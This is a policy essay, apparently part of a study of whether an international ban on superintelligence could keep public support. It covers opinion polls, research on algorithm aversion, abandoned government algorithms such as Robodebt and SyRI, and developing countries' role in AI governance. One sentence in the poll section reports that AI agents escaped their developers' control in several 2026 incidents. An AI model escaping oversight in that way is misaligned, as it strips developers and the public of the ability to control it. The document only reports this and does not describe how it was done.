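This is the best evidence so far that fairer policing can reduce crime, and it partly answers Nagin and Telep. But residents of the two sets of hot spots did not differ significantly in how legitimate they thought the police were. Either the training worked in some other way, or a survey of whole neighbourhoods missed a change among the few people who had dealt with the officers. So the trial supports Tyler's advice that police should treat people fairly more than it supports his theory that fair treatment reduces crime by making the police seem legitimate.

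AI inspectors could easily explain their decisions and listen to complaints. This might get them more help from engineers and data-centre managers, who see violations first. It would be less likely to persuade a government that wanted to keep the inspectors out.

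## Surveys of public support for limits on AI

No country has voted on whether to ban superintelligence, so opinion polls are the nearest thing to the votes in those experiments. Most of these polls come from the United States, where majorities have wanted slower AI development for several years. In 2023, 72% of American voters wanted to slow it down and 8% to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. It is much harder to tell how many would support a ban, and for how long.

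### The Future of Life Institute's survey

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, sponsored the poll that accompanied the Statement on Superintelligence. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

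The 64% combines two different opinions. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) shows that 30% of adults wanted superhuman AI never to be developed. The other 34% or so would allow it once someone had confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. This second group might support a temporary ban like the one in the MIRI draft, but not a permanent one.

The institute describes the 5% as supporters of "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". This understates support for the way companies work now, because about 11% more wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes, which is arguably closer to the status quo.

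Respondents read that superhuman AI means systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that many researchers think such systems could follow within months or weeks of AI that matches human experts, and that proponents expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. This description is fairly balanced, but some respondents were probably forming an opinion on the subject for the first time.

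Respondents' answers to other questions were not always consistent. When asked about several approaches separately, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. Among the people who knew least about what AI can do, the pause was the second most popular approach, yet 39% supported unrestricted development. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavy regulation, their most popular choice, so some must have supported both. Survey researchers have long known that some people agree with almost anything a pollster suggests.

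About two-thirds of adults also expected companies to develop superhuman AI anyway. Many of them seem to be accepting a technology they would rather stop.

### Polls after the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped their developers' control in several incidents, and in September the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development. These events don't seem to have changed many minds about the pace of AI. That October, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow.

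In February, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In May, the figure was 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Excluding the 16% of Pew's respondents who were unsure, about 75% thought AI was advancing too quickly, which is more than the Associated Press found in October. Figures from different pollsters are hard to compare, but there is no sign of a large rise.

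Wanting AI slowed did not lead most people to want it stopped. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most worried AI models would harm people on their own, but very few wanted to stop AI completely. Respondents hoped for medical discoveries and thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

Opinion can change quickly when AI affects people's own neighbourhoods. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of mostly the same people, in February–March and June–July. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI barely changed, from 65% to 68%, while the share who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%.

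### How the alternatives change the answer

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours tighter rules, gave 1,007 likely voters a series of forced choices, described in its *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The ban they were asked about would have made it "illegal for the time being" to build anything more powerful than existing AI until further research proved it safe (AI Policy Institute, *AI Toplines*, 2026). Fathom, an American AI governance organisation, asked about other trade-offs that spring, as summarised in its *AI Governance*.

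| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 63% | 17% |
| The same ban, or mandatory safety standards (AI Policy Institute) | 21% | 66% |
| No data centres locally, or data centres with no AI rules (AI Policy Institute) | 57% | 21% |
| No data centres locally, or data centres with AI safety rules (AI Policy Institute) | 38% | 47% |
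| International coordination on AGI, or full US control over its own AI (Fathom) | 49% | 41% |

So a ban is popular mainly as an alternative to doing nothing. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, which sounds much like a ban. The standards in the forced choice were supposed to prevent AI from evading human control, so voters may have thought that standards would give them the benefit of a ban without an actual ban. MIRI would say that no such standards exist, because nobody knows how to control superintelligence. Voters persuaded by MIRI might choose differently.

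### Losing the lead to China

Of the possible drawbacks of limiting AI, pollsters have asked most about a rival getting ahead. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025 about eight in ten voters preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters wanted stricter rules even if this might give China the lead. Respondents were less cautious in an older poll by America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned group. After they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 33% wanted development as fast as possible, up 14 points from their first answers.

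Support for limits on AI is lower when Americans would have to share control. Fathom found that 83% would slow the development of AGI until people understood the risks better, but only 49% chose international coordination over full US control. If the same people answered both questions, at least two-fifths of those who wanted a slowdown did not choose coordination. When the AI Policy Institute asked about shared safety standards, which sound less demanding, 55% were in favour and 26% against, even though respondents had heard that China might carry on without restrictions.

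Americans therefore seem more willing to risk losing a race than to let other governments restrain them. This is a problem for the MIRI draft, which would put Chinese inspectors in American data centres and give Beijing a veto. America's New Majority Project also found that 74% of respondents didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international limits on AI. Levi's quasi-voluntary compliance would be hard to sustain among people who expected the other side to cheat.

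### Costs that pollsters have hardly tested

There is much less evidence about the other drawbacks of a ban. Fathom found that 86% thought it important to verify AI systems "even if it slows innovation", but slower innovation is vague and may sound harmless to people who already think AI is moving too fast. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland found that bipartisan majorities supported five proposals to regulate AI, though they were receptive to the argument that regulation can harm innovation.

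No published survey appears to have asked whether people would accept inspectors monitoring their computers for decades, or higher prices for online services, to prevent superintelligence. *Justifying Privacy Intrusions through AI Policy Trade-offs*, an experiment registered in March 2026, may provide some evidence on privacy.

Lost medical progress could be the most unpopular effect of a ban. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI that matches human experts, a higher share than for any other benefit. The MIRI draft would allow existing medical AI, so its supporters could argue that patients would lose little at first. That argument would be harder to make after twenty years, when people could blame the ban for every disease doctors still couldn't cure.

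### China, India, South Africa and elsewhere

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, asking them to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. Overall, people chose a proposal that put safety first about 56% of the time and one that put innovation first about 44% of the time.

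| Country | Safety or innovation? | International or national rules? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Safety, strongly | No clear preference |
| China | No statistically significant preference | National |
| India | Safety, modestly | International |
| South Africa, Brazil | Safety, moderately | International |
| Germany, United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | International |

The two countries that would run the MIRI agreement are the only two whose people didn't prefer international rules. Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI, but they preferred their own government to do it. About 84% of people in China are excited about AI, compared with 38% in the United States, according to Stanford University figures in The Washington Post's *Americans are down on AI. These two caricatures are to blame* (2026). Some Chinese respondents may have given answers they thought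 their government would approve of, so the results could overstate their enthusiasm and their preference for national control.

Support for regulation was lowest in India and South Africa, though still substantial. South Africa was the only African country in the study and does not represent the rest of the continent well. Lundgren and Tallberg didn't give respondents the option of a ban or a pause, so their results show what people want from regulation but not whether they would give up superintelligence.

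### From an answer to decades of enforcement

People can tell a pollster they support a limit without doing anything to uphold it. From 1974, the United States had a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour. Polls over the following decade regularly found that around three-quarters of Americans approved of it, yet most drivers on rural interstate highways exceeded it. Few supporters of an AI ban would be tempted to break it themselves, but for it to last, they would have to keep electing governments that paid for inspections and sometimes threatened other countries, even when those voters cared more about jobs or prices.

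Political scientists call the weight people give to an issue its salience. The salience of AI is rising, and 74% of voters told the AI Policy Institute they expected AI to become a more important political issue. Analysts at The Argument, an American magazine, compare AI to abortion. Polls had shown that overturning Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. An AI disaster might similarly turn a weak preference into one that decides elections. The incidents of 2026 apparently weren't frightening enough to do this.

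People also need to trust whoever enforces the rules. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), an analysis of an American survey, found that people were more likely to support slowing or banning AI if they thought it was risky and trusted the government to regulate it. But in the Associated Press poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI.

The same problem appears in a survey of 2,000 Americans by the research organisation RAND. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI at 6 or more out of 10. But when RAND asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, the most common answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues interpret this answer as having no opinion, although it could equally mean that people distrusted every option.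 More than half of those who did choose preferred a multinational or public-private partnership, a more encouraging result for an international agency.

### Party and age

Republicans and Democrats differ less on AI than on many issues, but the gap varies between polls. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted companies to prove they could control AI smarter than humans before building it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that summer, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had regulated AI too little. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI.

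Politicians could widen these gaps by taking sides. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. President Trump opposes even slowing AI down. A ban may not survive many changes of government if voters come to see it as a left-wing cause.

Young people's opinions matter most for a ban meant to last decades, but polls of them give conflicting results. In the Associated Press poll, Americans under 30 were more concerned than those over 60. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, by contrast, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. The institute polled volunteers from online panels, which tend to be least reliable for young adults. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards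 AI had become less favourable after improving for two years, with an especially large change among young adults.

### Support after a restriction begins

People sometimes like a restriction more once they have lived with it. Ireland banned smoking in pubs in 2004, and within about a year support for a total ban in pubs rose from 13% to 46% among Irish smokers. Support for Stockholm's congestion charge rose from about a third of residents before it began in 2006 to about two-thirds several years later. But Prohibition lost support among Americans over time.

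An AI ban would bring no benefit as noticeable as cleaner air in Irish pubs or lighter traffic in Stockholm. Germany's exit from nuclear power is a closer comparison, because people supported it largely out of fear of an accident. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Germany's parliament voted overwhelmingly to close the country's remaining reactors. The last three closed in April 2023, after a surge in energy prices, and 59% of Germans in a poll for the broadcaster ARD called this the wrong decision. The government closed them anyway, partly because the operators had spent years preparing to shut down. An AI ban would be more vulnerable to a loss of public support, because companies that wanted to build superintelligence would probably be pressing the government to lift it.

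## Whether people accept decisions made by algorithms

RAND asked Americans whom they would trust to manage AI monitoring, but software would probably handle much of this work. A lasting ban could use automated systems to monitor how data centres use their chips, judge whether a training run breaks the limits, or allocate permitted computing power. Such systems would have algorithmic authority, the power to make decisions that bind people. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on whether people trust algorithms, and several governments have used algorithms to make decisions about their citizens.

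### Forecasts and advice

The two best-known studies appear to contradict each other. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) asked people to forecast how well real business students had done, or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical formula's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. Before choosing, some watched the formula make 10 or 15 forecasts, some watched the person, some watched both, and some watched neither.

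People's errors were 15–29% larger than the formula's in forecasts about students and 90–97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Yet participants who had watched the formula make forecasts were less likely to bet on it. This was true even of those who had seen it beat the person, though in one of the smaller studies that result could have been chance. In the first study, confidence in the formula averaged 3.0 out of 5 among people who had watched neither the formula nor the person, and 2.5 among those who had watched the formula. Seeing themselves make larger errors had no statistically significant effect on people's confidence in their own forecasts.

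Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer an algorithm's advice. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph and then saw the same estimate, which was one pound too low. Those told it came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way towards it, compared with 30% for those told it came from other people. Logg and her co-authors found the same preference when people forecast song rankings and romantic attraction. When they asked 119 researchers to predict the result on attraction, the researchers on average expected the opposite.

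The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake, and in Dietvorst's studies people who hadn't seen it make one usually chose the algorithm too. It also matters whose judgement the algorithm replaces, as Logg and colleagues found that the preference for it weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result. Experienced arms inspectors might also be slow to trust an automated monitor.

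Nobody in these experiments had to obey an algorithm. People could ignore the advice about the photograph, and those who bet on the formula chose to. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, which people cannot do with a binding decision.

An automated monitor would also make many visible mistakes, because violations of an AI ban would be rare. Suppose it checks 100,000 training runs a year, catches all 10 that break the rules, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would accuse about 1,000 innocent operators, so 99% of its accusations would be false. Inspectors could clear most of them quickly, but if Dietvorst and colleagues are right, companies would remember the errors better than the monitor's 99% accuracy.

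### Which tasks people hand over

In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 163 such studies, with 82,078 participants in total. They found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and don't think the decision needs to take account of individual circumstances. Otherwise, people prefer a human.

The preference for AI averaged 0.27 standard deviations, and the preference for humans averaged 0.50. If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.50 means about 69% of people judging a human would give a better rating than the average person judging an AI. The preference for AI was stronger in what people said than in what they did. Across countries, the preference for AI was stronger where unemployment was low, and the preference for humans was stronger where education and internet use were high.

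*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) covers two decades of experiments on consumers, with 76,142 participants. Aversion averaged 0.21 standard deviations but had shrunk almost to zero in the most recent years. It was smaller in more realistic studies and larger in transport and public safety. Much of what psychologists know about algorithm aversion may therefore be out of date, since Dietvorst's participants judged a simple formula and many people now use AI chatbots every day. The two analyses disagree on some points. Zehnle and colleagues report the worst reactions to robots, whereas Qin and colleagues found that people liked robots more than intangible algorithms.

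Averages can also hide lasting disagreement. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people are about equally divided when they choose between a human and an algorithm in various settings. Many switch to the algorithm after learning more about it, but many others don't.

According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud and sorting large datasets, and to resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. Counting chips sounds like the first group, while deciding whether a laboratory had a good reason for an unusual training run sounds more like the second. However, people who favour AI for detecting fraud probably don't expect to be accused by it themselves. Three of the four failed government systems described below were meant to detect fraud or overpaid benefits.

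### Fairness when a decision binds

Researchers have also asked people about decisions that affect someone's life. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies, 14 of which compared the fairness of human and algorithmic decisions. The results were mixed. In one survey, 54% thought AI would decide more fairly and 33% thought a human would. Students in another study considered an algorithm fairer for university admissions, but people mostly preferred human decisions in criminal justice and hiring because they thought algorithms ignored context.

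Stakes alone don't explain the pattern. One study found that people considered algorithms fairer than humans for high-impact decisions in health and justice. Another found that people considered humans fairer for complex decisions and algorithms fairer for simple ones. An important decision can be simple, so these findings may be compatible. An AI inspectorate would make both simple and complex decisions, since it is easy to tell whether a cluster has more than 16 chips and much harder to tell whether a research project is really about superintelligence.

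Whether people accept an algorithm's decisions also depends on who would decide instead. In an American experiment on policing, Black respondents rated automated decisions as fairer than human ones, but only when the human force had few Black officers. For the same reason, a small country might prefer an algorithm to a council of the United States and China, unless it thought those two governments had written the algorithm.

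Students who thought an admissions algorithm was unfair were more inclined to protest, and those who objected to its procedure were more inclined to leave the university. Job applicants who felt an algorithm had treated them badly were more likely to consider suing. These were stated intentions, mostly in response to imagined situations. Nearly all the evidence comes from Western democracies, with 23 of the 39 studies from the United States and only one from China. Starke and colleagues noted the same bias in the published version of the review (2022), which covers 58 studies.

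Waldman and Martin, in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, asked people directly about legitimacy. Each respondent rated 30 short descriptions of a government decision, made either by a group of people or by a computer program. The decisions ranged from which potholes to fix to which prisoners to release on parole. They randomly varied the data used, the error rate and the safeguards, so they could estimate how much each one affected the ratings.

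They found that human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate, even when the system was likely to make significant errors. Oversight helped most for important decisions such as parole, policing and healthcare. The same error rate damaged the legitimacy of human decision-makers more than that of algorithms, the reverse of what Dietvorst found for confidence. Perhaps reading about an error rate has a weaker effect than watching a machine make a mistake when your own money is at stake.

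Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, studied decisions by companies and found that weaker safeguards, such as notices and impact statements, generally didn't make the decisions seem more legitimate. An AI agency that let software issue its orders might therefore gain little acceptance by publishing its monitoring policy.

### Publishing the code or explaining the decision

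Tyler's work on fair treatment suggests that people want reasons for a decision. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested this in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* by separating two forms of openness. Accessibility means outsiders can inspect the algorithm, while explainability means the person affected learns why the algorithm reached its result. Participants read about either a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, or a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more.

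Explanations increased trust more than access to the algorithm did, and also partly increased trust in the official responsible. But the effects differed between the two scenarios. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the study and again found that explanations helped, but they found that access mattered too. FORRT, an organisation that tracks replications, classes the outcome as mixed.

*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) reports two further experiments, in which explanations of any form increased both trust and trusting behaviour. People may simply like to see a government make the effort to explain. If so, explanations would be an easy way to win acceptance, but people might also trust a bad system because it came with one.

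An inspectorate that searches for hidden data centres would find it awkward to explain its decisions. If it told a company exactly which pattern of electricity use had made it suspicious, the company could avoid that pattern next time. Governments have kept fraud-detection systems secret for the same reason.

### Four systems that governments abandoned

Australia, the Netherlands and England have all withdrawn automated systems after court rulings or public anger.

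| System | What it decided | Error or harm | Who resisted | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt (Australia) | Whether people on benefits owed money | Unlawful debts of about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people | Recipients, legal aid lawyers, tribunal members | 2015–2019 |
| Childcare benefit risk model (Netherlands) | Which claims officials should check | Foreign nationality raised the risk score, in a system that wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud | Parents, their lawyers, journalists, two members of parliament | 2013–2020 |
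| SyRI (Netherlands) | Which people to report as possible benefit or tax cheats | Secret profiling that violated the right to private life | Privacy groups, a trade union | 2014–2020 |
| A-level grading (England) | School-leavers' final grades when Covid cancelled exams | Lowered 39% of the grades that teachers had proposed | Pupils, parents, teachers, members of parliament | Four days in August 2020 |

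Robodebt made a simple averaging error. It spread a person's annual income from the tax office evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income for the other half. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would record A$1,000 of unreported income for every fortnight she was on benefits. Staff had previously checked such discrepancies with employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

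From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and the tribunal did not publish these rulings, so most recipients never heard of them. The government did not concede until November 2019, in a Federal Court test case, and it later repaid about A$750 million. Two mothers told a royal commission that the debts had contributed to their sons' suicides. In 2023 the commission concluded that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

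In the Dutch childcare scandal, people did more of the damage than the risk model. The model selected claims for checking, but officials made the accusations and demanded that parents repay whole years of benefits over small mistakes such as a missing signature. The courts upheld this harsh reading of the law until 2019. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who reviewed high-risk claims were not told why the model had picked them. Waldman and Martin's respondents valued human review more than any other safeguard, but these reviewers could not tell whether the model was wrong.

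SyRI combined data from many government agencies, and officials used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind it. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but objected that nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. The campaigners therefore didn't have to prove that SyRI had accused the wrong people, which would have been nearly impossible without seeing the model. The government did not appeal.

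In 2020, England's exam regulator asked teachers to propose A-level grades and rank their pupils. An algorithm then gave each school roughly the spread of grades that its past pupils had earned, so an outstanding pupil at a school with no recent top grades had almost no chance of getting one. Pupils in very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which favoured private schools. Overall, the algorithm awarded A or A* to 27.6% of entries, up from 25.2% in 2019, but this didn't reassure pupils who had lost a university place. After protests, the government switched to the teachers' grades, and the share of A and A* grades rose to about 38%.

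### Why one lasted four days and others lasted years

Robodebt may have been the most clearly defective of the four, yet it lasted about four years. Australians on benefits received their debt letters one at a time, and many assumed that they had made a mistake or were alone. The A-level algorithm, by contrast, upset hundreds of thousands of families on a single morning, and pupils could compare results within minutes. Each pupil knew that many others were angry, which is what people in Granovetter's model of riots need to know before they join in. The pupils' parents also came from every class and political party.

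Neither national government lost an election over these systems. Australia's governing coalition won an election in May 2019 while Robodebt was still running. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the benefits scandal in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party came first in the election two months later. A system can apparently lose all legitimacy among the people accused under it while the government keeps most of its support among everyone else. The affected people needed courts, tribunals, journalists and members of parliament for their objections to have an effect.

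An AI treaty would govern some actors that are much harder to ignore than Robodebt's victims were. A falsely accused great power could switch off the monitor, expel the inspectors or leave the treaty. Smaller states and individual researchers would be more like those victims, and the treaty might mistreat them for years without endangering its own survival.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister. Earlier that year it had started helping people get official documents as an assistant on the government's website. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on public contracts and make them completely free of corruption. Opposition politicians protested in parliament and called the appointment unconstitutional.

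The legal change was smaller than it sounded. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a person still answered for whatever it did. The government also gave few details about how officials would supervise it. Although an algorithm can't take bribes, the people who write its instructions and supply its data still can. In December 2025 a court put the head and deputy head of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging contracts.

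Diella is therefore poor evidence about whether people would accept an AI minister. Rama had just won an election, so he could claim some consent, but he announced the appointment after the vote. The idea still has appeal, because where people think officials are corrupt, a machine may seem fairer for the same reason that automated policing seemed fairer to some Black Americans.

### Automated decisions that people live with

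Researchers and journalists pay more attention to scandals than to systems that work, so a list of failures gives a distorted picture. In professional tennis, cameras and software have largely replaced human line judges. From 2006, players could use the system to challenge human calls, and over the years they saw how often it corrected those calls. Wimbledon dropped line judges in 2025. During one match that year, an operator accidentally switched the system off on part of the court, and it missed several calls. The organisers apologised and kept the system. Dietvorst's results might have led us to expect a worse reaction, but the players had long experience of human line judges.

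People can also accept algorithmic decisions when the stakes are much higher than in tennis. An algorithm helps decide which Americans receive donated kidneys, and people die waiting. Data & Society's *Governing an Algorithm in the Wild* recounts that a new version replaced the old one in December 2014, after more than a decade of debate and planning. That history is evidence of public deliberation, but it doesn't show how patients felt about the result. In 2023, after abandoning a medical formula that had made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, officials began to restore the waiting time those patients had lost.

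The kidney system has an advantage over Robodebt because everyone understands that there are too few kidneys, and being refused one isn't an accusation of wrongdoing. An AI agency that divided a fixed amount of computing power among hospitals and universities would have a similar advantage, but an agency that accused laboratories of secret research would not.

Some disputed systems also survive. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and rates their legitimacy by whether they justify decisions in terms people could reasonably accept. The ratings concern normative legitimacy and are one analyst's judgement. Rost rates American regulation of AI medical devices as adequate because manufacturers must provide evidence that any qualified person can review. The regulator had authorised more than 1,250 such devices by early 2025.

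Rost rates the legitimacy of algorithms used in criminal sentencing as strained. The best-known, COMPAS, predicts who will reoffend only slightly better than untrained volunteers, and its maker keeps the method secret. Wisconsin's Supreme Court nonetheless let judges consult COMPAS, provided they receive written warnings and don't let it determine the sentence. Defendants acquiesce because they have little choice.

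The most useful example for a lasting arrangement may be the system that has assigned new American doctors to hospitals since the 1950s. Doctors rank hospitals, hospitals rank doctors, and an algorithm produces a match that both sides have agreed in advance to accept. The algorithm provisionally pairs each doctor with the hospital highest on their list that will take them. If the hospital prefers a later applicant, the doctor loses the place and the algorithm tries the next hospital on their list. This continues until no pairings change.

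Setting aside complications such as couples who want jobs in the same city, the result is stable, meaning that no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to the matches they got. No pair therefore has a reason to make a private deal. The economist Alvin Roth compared eight matching schemes in British medicine. The two that produced stable matches survived, while four of the six that didn't were abandoned, partly because doctors and hospitals arranged jobs between themselves beforehand. The sample is small, and two unstable schemes lasted anyway, but the comparison suggests that people keep to an algorithm's decisions more readily when they can't do better by going around it.

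An agency could use this idea to assign researchers to approved AI projects. The idea would be much harder to apply to a ban on superintelligence, because a company that wants to build the technology and an investor who wants to fund it would both prefer a private deal.

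## Developing countries and exclusion from AI governance

A small country might accept an automated inspector more readily if it had helped write the inspector's rules. Most governments have had little part in writing international rules on AI. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI counted the parties to seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Of the UN's 193 members, seven were party to all of them and 118 to none.

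| Regional group | Countries party to none of the seven |
|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| Africa | 48 of 54 |

The seven countries that were party to all seven initiatives in the Advisory Body's count are the members of the G7, a group of rich democracies. Only G7 members could have been party to all of them, because one was a statement by the G7's own ministers. Some of the others, such as the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, were open to any government, so a few of the 118 countries that joined none may have been uninterested or short of staff. The Advisory Body also left out UN agreements such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which nearly every country had adopted.

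None of the seven initiatives limited what a company could train. The missing countries therefore lost influence over declarations and agendas more than over binding rules. That could still matter, since the governments that meet early tend to decide which problems a later treaty will address.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN has since given every government a place in the discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity, with at most two from any country. Each Dialogue has one chair from a developing country and one from a developed country.

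The consensus lasted less than six months. On 12 February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on appointing the experts, as the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained and 72 members cast no vote. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", although two of the experts were American. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert, who it said had links to a state-owned bank.

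The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. The chairs noted agreement on four points that hardly anyone would oppose: AI could help development; countries have very unequal access to computing power and skills; AI must respect human rights and protect children; and no government or company can govern AI alone.

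*Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, examines the delegations' statements. It finds that governments disagreed even on whether to mention human rights and said very little about where to address AI as a threat to peace or security. The governments' shared theme was access to the technology.

The Dialogue could not have limited superintelligence even if every delegation had wanted to. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the panel's reports to be "non-prescriptive" and limits the Dialogue to two days a year, ending with a summary by its chairs. Neither body may consider military AI. They have no inspectors and no new UN budget, and the Assembly may reconsider their future in its session that begins in September 2027. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, and its chairs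 will try to get governments to agree on priorities.

In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that someone asked Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, how the UN could give poorer countries real power instead of "a performative seat at the table". She replied that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible".

### New Delhi, BRICS and Shanghai

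Developing countries have also tried to change the agenda elsewhere. In February 2026 India hosted the fourth in a series of global AI summits, the first in a developing country. The series began in Britain in 2023 as a meeting about AI safety. In New Delhi, safety was one of seven themes, which included skills and wider access to computing power. Dozens of governments endorsed a voluntary declaration. Campaigners and researchers, many of them from developing countries, used the summit to prepare submissions for Geneva, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

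BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, had made similar demands in July 2025. Its leaders wanted the UN to lead on AI governance and poorer countries to get fairer access to the technology.

China went further by founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to create it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more signed at the end of the month. Its members include Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, South Africa and Kenya, but no member of the G7 or the European Union, and India has stayed out. By November it had 38 founding members, and China had been the first to ratify the agreement, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

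At least seven of the 13 African countries that had joined WAICO by August had been party to none of the seven initiatives in the Advisory Body's count, since only six African countries had been party to any. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 members contain nearly half the world's population. Adding up their populations gives closer to 40%, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

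WAICO's members will govern it through a council, and its first priority is to help them build AI skills and get access to the technology. It has no power to restrict anyone's AI. SESEC thinks it is unclear whether the members will shape its standards or adopt China's.

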